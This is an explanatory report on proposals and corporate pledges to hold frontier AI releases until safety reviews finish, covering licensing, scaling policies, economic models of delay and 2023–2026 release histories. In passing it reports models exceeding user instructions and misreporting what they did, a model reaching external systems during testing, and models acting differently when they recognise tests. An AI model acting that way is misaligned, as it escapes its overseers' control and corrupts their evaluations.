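# Proposals to Make Frontier AI Releases Wait for Safety Reviews

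## What it means to make an AI release wait for a safety review

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable that exist at the time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and for most of the technology's short history each company has decided for itself when to release a new one. Since 2023, various researchers, legislators and company leaders have proposed that a developer should not release a powerful model until someone has shown that it is safe enough, or at least until a minimum review period has passed.

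*Release* means making a model available outside the company that built it, whether to the public, customers or selected partners. *Assurance* is the work of producing and checking evidence that a model is safe enough for a stated use. The use matters because the same model can be safe enough for one group of people and not for another. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1 describes one model released under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra blocks on risky biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos has looser blocks, and only vetted people and organizations get direct access.

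People who want releases to wait for a safety review think developers should release models only as fast as they can check that the models are safe. If testers need six weeks, the model waits six weeks, and if nobody yet knows how to test for some serious danger, it waits until someone does. Competition pushes developers to do the opposite, which is to set the launch date first and give testers whatever time is left. An April news report, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), linked a change in OpenAI's safety rules to the pressure to deploy quickly: the company had reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections.

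### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text and other data (pretraining), then trains it further to behave as a useful assistant (post-training). The resulting model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called its *weights*, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. During training, the developer saves snapshots for testing. Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and so better shows what the model could help a determined criminal do.

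Training and safety work overlap. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to anything outside. During internal deployment, the company uses its own model, tests the model's behavior and monitors it closely. The third stage is external deployment, which this report calls release. Assessment can take place throughout these stages, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also allows for it after release.

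Early signs in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of spring 2026, suggested that it would be very capable, so Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review of a model's behavior before letting its staff use it widely. Internal use began on February 24. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. In April, Anthropic released it only to selected partners that maintain important software, for defensive work. General users had to wait until June for a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had made wider release conditional on new safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

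The assurance work between the first snapshot and the launch starts with capability tests, which measure what a model can do when testers try hard to bring out its abilities. They give it exam questions and long practical tasks, or measure how much better people perform with its help. They then compare the results with danger thresholds the developer chose in advance. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon.

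A low score on such a test may only mean that the testers failed to draw the ability out. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time result as a lower bound, according to a passage that METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, collected in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A newer problem is that a model may recognize when it is being tested and behave differently than it would elsewhere. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) highlights OpenAI's published finding that its November 2026 model showed more signs of this recognition than its predecessor.

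Developers can still release a model that has a dangerous capability. OpenAI rated that same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its scale, and released it with what the company called its strongest safeguards yet. Developers therefore test the safeguards as well. The layers of safeguards include training the model to refuse requests, separate filter software (classifiers) that blocks dangerous exchanges, and monitoring of users after launch. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this layering "defence-in-depth", a way to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails.

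SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on or off. One test involved getting past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run to catch orders for dangerous sequences. With the biological filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models at the same point had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. An ordinary customer would probably not have noticed the difference, since the versions with full production safeguards had blocked everything throughout. But the model's own refusals still mattered, because attackers can sometimes trick the filters and a developer may turn them off for trusted users.

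That was also an example of outside evaluation, in which people who do not work for the developer test the model before launch. SecureBio got access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, 22 days after SecureBio first got access. Because the fix arrived in time, an outsider can't tell from these dates whether OpenAI would have delayed the launch if the results had been worse.

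The difference shows when a result is bad and the launch is near. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) added that in tests the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done. Beaumont described a delay, while IANS described a cancellation. The flagship OpenAI released in November was numbered 6.2.

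After testing a model, the developer reports the results in a *system card*, a document published with the model that describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, has chapters on jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards), false statements and unwanted behavior, and includes sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, the day the model was released, so the public received the evidence with the model and had no chance to object beforehand.

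A *safety case* is more ambitious than a system card because it must include an argument from the results to a conclusion about risk, not just a list of results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk", of the kind that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

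The card and the case are based on the developer's *safety framework*, a published policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. The framework usually also establishes who makes the decision, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all keep it inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination about a model's effect on risk. For any model that has reached one of its danger thresholds, Google DeepMind requires an internal body to find the safety case adequate before an external launch.

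### Why release is the usual point of control

Before release, one organization holds the model and can see most of what happens to it. After release, many people can use it, some with bad intentions, and the developer can't undo what they have already done. How much control the developer keeps depends on how it releases the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can still watch for misuse, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights instead, it loses that control, because people can copy the file, remove the safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't recall every copy. METR notes in its comparison that deployment safeguards work only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure.

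Even if a model never leaves its developer's servers, competitors can collect its answers and train a cheaper model to imitate it, which is called distillation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes distillation from a model's written-out reasoning as a highly effective way to reproduce advanced capabilities quickly, with far less computing than the original took. The imitation would remain even if the developer withdrew the original model.

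Harm can also arise before release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing. Some later proposals therefore also cover training and the use of models inside companies.

### The kinds of rule

A *completion gate* forbids release until specified assurance work is finished or has reached a required result. Similarly, people often can't move into a new building until an inspector has approved the wiring and fire exits, however long that takes. xAI has published a completion gate that requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark before deployment.

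A rule that makes a release wait until a safety review is finished has to define "finished", which is harder for an AI model than for a fire exit. Anthropic wrote that it relies more and more on subjective impressions to judge capability, because Mythos Preview had reached the top of many objectively scored tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI learned from limited internal use of a model built for long tasks that the model failed in ways its pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. A rule can therefore require particular evidence before release, but not certainty that the model is safe.

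A *time gate* forbids release until a set number of days has passed, whatever the review has found. Some US states similarly make couples wait a few days between getting a marriage license and marrying, and nobody examines the couple during the wait. Supporters of a time gate for AI expect testers to use the waiting period, but when it ends, the developer may release the model even if the tests had alarming results, unless another rule forbids it.

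A *lapse rule* lets the developer release if the reviewer misses its deadline, just as a lease might let a tenant sublet if the landlord has not answered a written request within 30 days. To the developer, this can look much like a time gate, since both set a date after which it may go ahead. But under a lapse rule the reviewer can stop the release by objecting before the deadline, whereas an objection has no effect under a pure time gate.

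A *notification duty* is a duty to tell an authority about a model, and it doesn't necessarily give that authority power to stop the release. For example, someone who opens a café in England has to register it with the local council. The council can't refuse the registration, but it learns where to send an inspector.

A *deployment condition* is a clause in a bill or law that forbids release unless the developer meets a safety requirement. A law that bars shops from selling a child's car seat unless it meets the official crash standard sets a similar condition. The term describes a legal form, so it overlaps with the section's other terms. For example, a clause that requires certain tests to be complete contains a completion gate. But a clause may instead require that the model pose no unreasonable risk, without listing tests to finish, and people can then argue long after the launch about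 whether the developer complied.

Real proposals combine these parts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes "release gate regulation" that would start by requiring companies to share their test results. In time, this requirement would grow into a completion gate run by regulators, who could decide whether to authorize a high-risk model based on independent tests. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, more safeguards or further training.

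### Four questions to ask of any rule

Two rules with the same name can have very different effects. Four questions reveal most of the differences.

1. Which models does it cover? A rule may pick them out by computing power, by measured capability or by the size of the company. It also has to deal with changes to old models: OpenAI's framework can apply again when the company releases the weights of a model that is already in use.
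2. Which event does it hold back? It could be sale to the public, access for a few partners, use by the company's own staff, or further training. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview shows how loose the word "release" can be. In one place the company writes that it decided to release the model to a small number of partners, and in another that the model has not been released.
3. Who decides? The developer, an outside evaluator, a government agency or a court might have the last word, and the one who decides may depend on evidence that somebody else produced.
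4. What happens if the review is late? Either the model waits or it goes out, and if the rule is silent on the point, the developer will probably be the one to choose.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can serve as a test case. It covers models that reach a capability level the company calls "High". OpenAI pledges not to deploy these models until their risks are "sufficiently minimized", and for models at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. The pledge sets no time limit, so a slow review should delay the launch. But OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and can reject the advisory group's recommendation, so the launch waits only as long as the leaders agree that the work is unfinished.

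A company can also hold a model back when no rule requires it to. Anthropic said that its decision not to offer Mythos Preview to everyone was not due to the requirements of its own safety framework. That policy would have allowed it to put the model on general sale in April.

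## 2023: The first calls to pause, license or delay

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key developers, and governments were to impose it if the developers couldn't agree on one quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

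The letter's proposed pause applied to training, so it would have prevented stronger models from being built while leaving GPT-4 on sale. The institute wanted labs and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also wanted faster progress on work that would take longer, such as setting up new regulators, tracking large pools of computing power and establishing liability for harm caused by AI.

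The letter gave no reason for choosing six months. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) responded to a worry about foreign rivals by saying that six months was too short for them to catch up. The institute also conceded there that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". These answers suggest that the length was chosen to be tolerable, not to match the time the work would take. The letter called for a pause of "at least" six months but did not otherwise specify what labs should do if the protocols were unfinished by then.

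The institute took the 1975 Asilomar conference as its precedent. Biologists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), and at Asilomar they agreed on rules for continuing safely. No AI lab paused its work after the letter. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected the letter to stop companies, which he described as locked in a "race to the bottom".

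### Licenses before release

Other proposals that year would have let training continue but required developers to get permission or pass a test before release. At a Senate hearing on May 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review before wide deployment, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new drugs. On July 25, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told senators that new models should have to pass safety tests, including tests by outsiders, before the public could use them.

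The fullest version came in July from 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons why ordinary product rules might fail: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once many people have it, and others can soon copy or steal what one company has built.

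The proposal described a license to deploy and possibly a second license to develop. To get the first, a developer would have to show that it met a set of safety standards. It would have to test whether the model had dangerous capabilities and whether people could control it, and let outside experts examine it. Depending on the assessed risk, the model could then be released without restrictions, released with extra safeguards, or not released. The license to deploy would be a completion gate run by a government agency, with no set number of days for the review.

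The development license might have required a company to have good security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before it began a new training run. Anderljung and colleagues argued that a release license alone could come too late, because thieves can take a model before launch and the company's own staff may already be using it. They compared the development license to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States, even for test flights.

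But they did not ask Congress to start licensing right away. They thought licenses were warranted only for the riskiest work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. Licensing the models of 2023, they thought, might burden developers more than the danger justified. Before licensing began, they wanted a robust and comprehensive set of tests for the standards to rely on, which nobody had yet, and a regulator with expert staff, because one without them would depend on the companies it was supposed to check. They also warned that licensing could entrench the biggest companies, which can best afford the paperwork.

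Comparisons with the FDA were common in this debate, and Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* examined where approval regulation would fit AI badly. Several of the difficulties are already visible in the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. Unlike an approved pill, a model can gain new abilities after launch as people find ways to draw them out, so its approval can become outdated. Drug companies can also run trials to a known standard, while AI testers in 2023 were still working out what to measure. And a model can affect the outside world before release if its developer uses it internally, whereas a drug in a laboratory has little outside effect.

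A government could still require approval, but this affects the order in which it should act. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed case for approval regulation of frontier models, sets out preparatory steps for governments to pursue seriously before they apply it.

### Biden's order: reports without approval

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an order that adopted the reporting requirements in these proposals but did not require developers to get permission. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defined "dual-use foundation models" as broad models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Examples were helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks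 and evading human control by deception. Adding safeguards didn't exempt a model, because the definition covered what it could do without them.

Until officials set technical criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models had to tell the government about current and planned training, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. The order gave officials no power to hold a model back because of an alarming test result, and developers didn't have to wait for anyone to read the results before releasing a model.

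President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He could end the duty without Congress because it rested on an executive order and not on a new law.

### The economic case for waiting

Economists took up the question the same year. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), first circulated in July 2023, presents a model in which slowing down a promising new technology can make sense. This wasn't obvious, because economists usually worry that new technology spreads too slowly.

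In the model, each sector of the economy uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an outcome called a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage in each will be proportional to how capable the technology has become by then. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers society's estimate of the chance that one is coming, however few sectors have adopted the technology.

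A planner who cares about everyone's welfare should then let a sector switch only when the gain today exceeds the expected loss. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the condition is:

N − O > μλη × [ O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − h) ]

N and O are what the sector produces per year with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. Their product is the yearly risk of getting stuck. The bracket is the resulting loss, which is all the future output of the old technology, plus the damage (δ times the new technology's output), minus what the new technology still produces. The discount rate ρ and the growth rates g (old) and h (new) turn these yearly amounts into present values.

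As years pass without a disaster, the estimated chance of one falls and the new technology pulls ahead of the old, so every sector eventually switches, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman ran an example with a 20% initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. Half the sectors could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, Bayes' rule lowers the 20% to about 8%. If the new technology grows only slightly faster than the old (2.6% a year against 2%), the formula gives only about 3% of sectors using it by then. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

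If the new technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because a technology that improves faster also does more damage if it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices little when the eventual gains are so large. This result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the output, faster growth makes earlier adoption better.

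In the model, private companies switch too early because they count only the damage that falls on them. One remedy is a tax set separately for each sector. Another is to delay only particular uses, by leaving low-risk sectors unrestricted and barring high-risk ones from switching until a set date.

The figures of 40 and 60 years describe how a technology spreads through a whole economy, not how long an AI model should wait for release. The inputs are also rough. The 20% is double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. Unlike models of racing developers, this one includes no rival who gets ahead while society waits. Its reasoning still applies to releases in one respect, which is that waiting can be worthwhile when mistakes are permanent and people can learn more over time.

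An example shows why those two conditions matter. Suppose a new AI model would be worth $10 billion a year to society for two years, but there is a one-in-five chance that it also does $40 billion of harm in each year of use. The expected gain is 10 − 0.2 × 40 = $2 billion a year, so releasing it looks worthwhile. Now suppose that tests will reveal by the end of the first year whether the model is harmful, and that nobody can withdraw it after release, as with published weights.

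Releasing the model now brings an expected $2 billion a year, or $4 billion over its two-year life. Waiting a year for tests brings nothing in the first year. In the second, there is a four-in-five chance that the tests have found no harm and society gets $10 billion, and a one-in-five chance that the model isn't released. The expected benefit of waiting is therefore 0.8 × $10 billion = $8 billion, twice that of releasing now.

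| Can people withdraw the model? | How do they learn about the harm? | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Tests during the first year | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| Yes | Tests during the first year | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| No | Only from public use | $4 billion | $2 billion |

If the developer can withdraw the model, releasing now is better, because society collects the first year's $2 billion and can still stop before the second. If only public use reveals the harm, nobody learns anything during the year of waiting, and society takes the same risk a year later. A time gate has the same effect if nobody tests the model during it.

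Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, made this last point against Acemoglu and Lensman. He replaced their assumption, which he called "lab learning", with learning by doing, in which wider use makes a harm more likely to be discovered. If people can reverse the adoption, a wide release can be right even when the first year has an expected loss. If the harm in the example were $60 billion, the first year would have an expected value of 10 − 12 = −$2 billion. But finding out whether the technology is harmful would be worth 0.8 × 10 = $8 billion in the second year, so a full release would be worth $6 billion more than never releasing.

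Gans's argument weakens when a release can't be reversed. He too sees a reason for caution then, though a limited early release may still be worthwhile for what people learn from it. Resolving the disagreement over frontier models therefore depends on facts about each danger. Testers can measure before launch how much a model helps someone make or use a known weapon, but they are much less likely to find out in a lab how it will affect schools or elections.

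A limited trial is the obvious compromise, and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, worked out when a regulator should insist on one. Their regulator should allow immediate full release only if:

u − s ≥ (N + χ) × E

Here u is what the product is worth to one user, and s is the expected harm to that user. E is the expected harm that one more user does to each other person, N is now the number of people, and χ is the developer's own exposure, which is at most that of one ordinary household. An unregulated developer counts only χ × E instead of N × E. By assumption, it also has a lower estimate of E than everyone else.

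If the product fails the condition, the regulator permits a trial on a limited number of users. The trial should be larger if the regulator can learn more from it, and smaller if it may do more harm to bystanders. Afterwards, the regulator reapplies the condition with the updated estimates and approves full release or orders the product off the market. In the $60 billion example, a trial on 5% of users would cost an expected $0.1 billion. If it resolved all the uncertainty, the total would be $7.9 billion, compared with $6 billion from releasing to everyone at once.

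In this model, requiring approval works better than taxing harm, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little tax and goes ahead. The regulator could raise the tax on optimists, but developers would then pretend to be pessimists. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example of such a trial. The example fits only loosely, because Anthropic chose the partners for defensive work on their software, not as a sample of users.

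*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, November 2023), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, reached a different conclusion. It found that requiring approval was not enough, because the developer also chose how novel to make its algorithm and still had reason to build something too risky. When testing cost little, mandatory testing combined with liability for harm came close to the best outcome, without the developer having to ask for permission. The 2026 model instead starts with an existing algorithm and focuses on disagreement about its risk. The case for requiring approval is therefore stronger if the concern is overconfident developers than if it is what developers choose to build.

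The 2026 model also measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. Under the same rule, a regulator that overestimates the danger would keep good products from the public, and that could not count as a mistake in the model.

### Was there anything to do with the time?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) wanted the industry to slow down but wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then", because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compared studying their alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehaved in ways researchers could learn from, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the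 risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei in effect puts 2023 in the bottom row of the table, where people learn nothing by waiting. He may well be right about alignment research. But the letter's signatories had also asked for safety protocols, auditors and regulators, and people could have worked on all of these without a dangerous model to study. Anderljung and colleagues complained that summer about a lack of tests and expertise. Amodei himself writes that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", and this was also true in 2023.

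It is harder to show that this work required anyone to stop training. Officials can hire experts and write standards while labs keep training models, and a pause helps only by keeping the models from advancing faster than officials can prepare. A six-month pause would have delayed the models only briefly. Still, a licensing agency founded that summer would have had almost three years of experience by the time Anthropic had to decide for itself who should get Mythos Preview.

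## 2023 to spring 2026: Developers' pledges to hold back unsafe models

On September 19, 2023, while Congress was still debating licenses for AI models, Anthropic (2023) published similar rules for itself in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet its own safety requirements for them. Scaling here means making models more capable, whether through more computing power or better methods. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

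### How an if-then pledge works

Under the pledge, a developer tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold. If it has, the developer won't release it, or won't train it further, until the required safeguard is in place.

Anthropic borrowed the idea of levels from the biosafety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its 2023 models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with having only search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

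Anthropic would test for these abilities every three months and whenever a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that the same performance would have required without better training methods. The tests were meant to set off an alarm at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. If the danger began at 6 units, for example, the alarm would be set at 1. A model that passed a test just below 1 unit would be tested again just below 4 and set off the alarm, when its effective compute could still grow by half before it became dangerous. A year later Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because nobody could predict such a margin with confidence.

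If a model set off the warning test and the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic would apply them and keep training. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause training and investigate. If the test had been too sensitive, the company would write a better one. If the model was close to the danger threshold, Anthropic would keep training paused until the protections against theft and escape were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down its weights, and executives would decide whether to delete them.

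Anthropic also promised not to release an ASL-3 model unless world-class experts had spent dozens of hours on each kind of danger and failed to get the model's help in causing a catastrophe while its safeguards were on. This went further than many companies' promises to run such tests.

This is a completion gate because release depends on a result rather than a date. The developer itself chooses the threshold, designs the test, judges the result and can amend the policy. In 2023 Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but the 2026 versions of the policy do not include that promise.

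### Other companies make similar promises

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a test version of its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate models low, medium, high or critical on four kinds of danger, taking the models' safeguards into account. It could release only models rated medium or below, and could keep developing only those rated high or below. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. If a model approached a dangerous capability before the protections were ready, the company would pause release or development, or take other steps such as building more precise tests.

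Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Besides the three above, they included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it couldn't keep below them. Each was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025, so at least four of the sixteen still had none ten months after the deadline. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them.

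### The safeguards of May 2025

The pledge had its first real test when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model fell well short of it. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic could not rule this out for Opus 4, so it released the model on May 22, 2025, with ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges about such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer.

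In both cases the developer kept its pledge by putting the promised safeguard in place when its model may have reached a threshold. It is harder to tell whether either launch was delayed, because a developer that sees a threshold coming can build the safeguards while it trains the model. Anthropic (2026) says its policy pushed it to build better classifiers. That is the company's own judgment, but it is plausible, since staff who want to launch a product will work hard to meet the conditions for launching it.

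Anthropic had loosened two other promises shortly before. In 2023 it had promised to define tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It dropped this rule in March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't emerge in distinct levels. Version 2.2 named some higher thresholds, such as substantially helping a state's weapons program, but left the details of the safeguards to a later update.

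The other change came on May 14, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4. The ASL-3 security standard no longer required the company to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to gain access to an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal it anyway. That may be right, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic was correcting an overly strict standard or lowering it to what the company could meet in time.

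### Promises that depend on rivals

In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It said it would loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

Developers then widened the exceptions. In October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protections. OpenAI added its clause about rivals that April, with four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change didn't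 meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the whole document as not "much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to models at the Critical level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went furthest in loosening these pledges. From February 24, 2026, the company no longer promised to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind. It presented this as a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet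 arisen". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Some of Anthropic's promises still apply whatever rivals do, such as its promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Its promises to delay now cover only "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or that seem to be doubling the pace of AI progress. The table shows how these promises work in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2.

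| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals that have such models, or soon will, clearly have strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| At least one close rival has weak safety measures | No delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

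The bottom row describes the race that the policy's critics fear most. Suppose two companies that have adopted this policy are level, and neither can show that its model is safe. Neither has promised to wait, because neither has a clear lead or can point to a rival with strong safety measures. Each could truthfully cite the other as its reason for going ahead.

The conditions also depend on Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which the company revised in April and again in July 2026. The July revision clarified that a dramatic speed-up from AI tools doesn't meet the threshold if other factors slow progress by as much.

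Anthropic has replaced its old pledge with a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. The August *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, sets out a long argument about whether the company's models might secretly work against it. These reports give outsiders far more to examine than the pledge did. But Anthropic doesn't have to publish one before each release, so most of the old requirement to finish safety work before release has become a requirement to explain the risks.

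### Releases that did wait

The first long wait came before any of these policies existed, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on March 14, 2023. The GPT-4 system card described the interval as time for safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvement. Some of that work also improved the product, so nobody can say how many of the months were a delay for safety. Microsoft had also been offering an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine since February. Before the launch, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how it might speed up competition between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect, but OpenAI did not wait.

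In 2025 OpenAI twice postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish. It first delayed the release in June to make use of an unexpected research result. On July 11, a week before the new date, Sam Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He set no new date and noted that nobody can take weights back once they are public. To see what an attacker might do with the weights, OpenAI's researchers trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The copy stayed below the High level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the company released the model, called gpt-oss, on August 5. Of all the delays up to April 2026, this one came closest to a working completion gate, because it had no fixed length and ended once the tests had established whether the model could reach the High level.

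Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which its staff began using on the day that version 3.0 took effect. In April 2026 the company restricted the model to partners who could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Delaying the launch would have kept the model from attackers for a while but left the flaws unrepaired. The restricted release gave defenders a head start, but it also let Anthropic choose which defenders got one.

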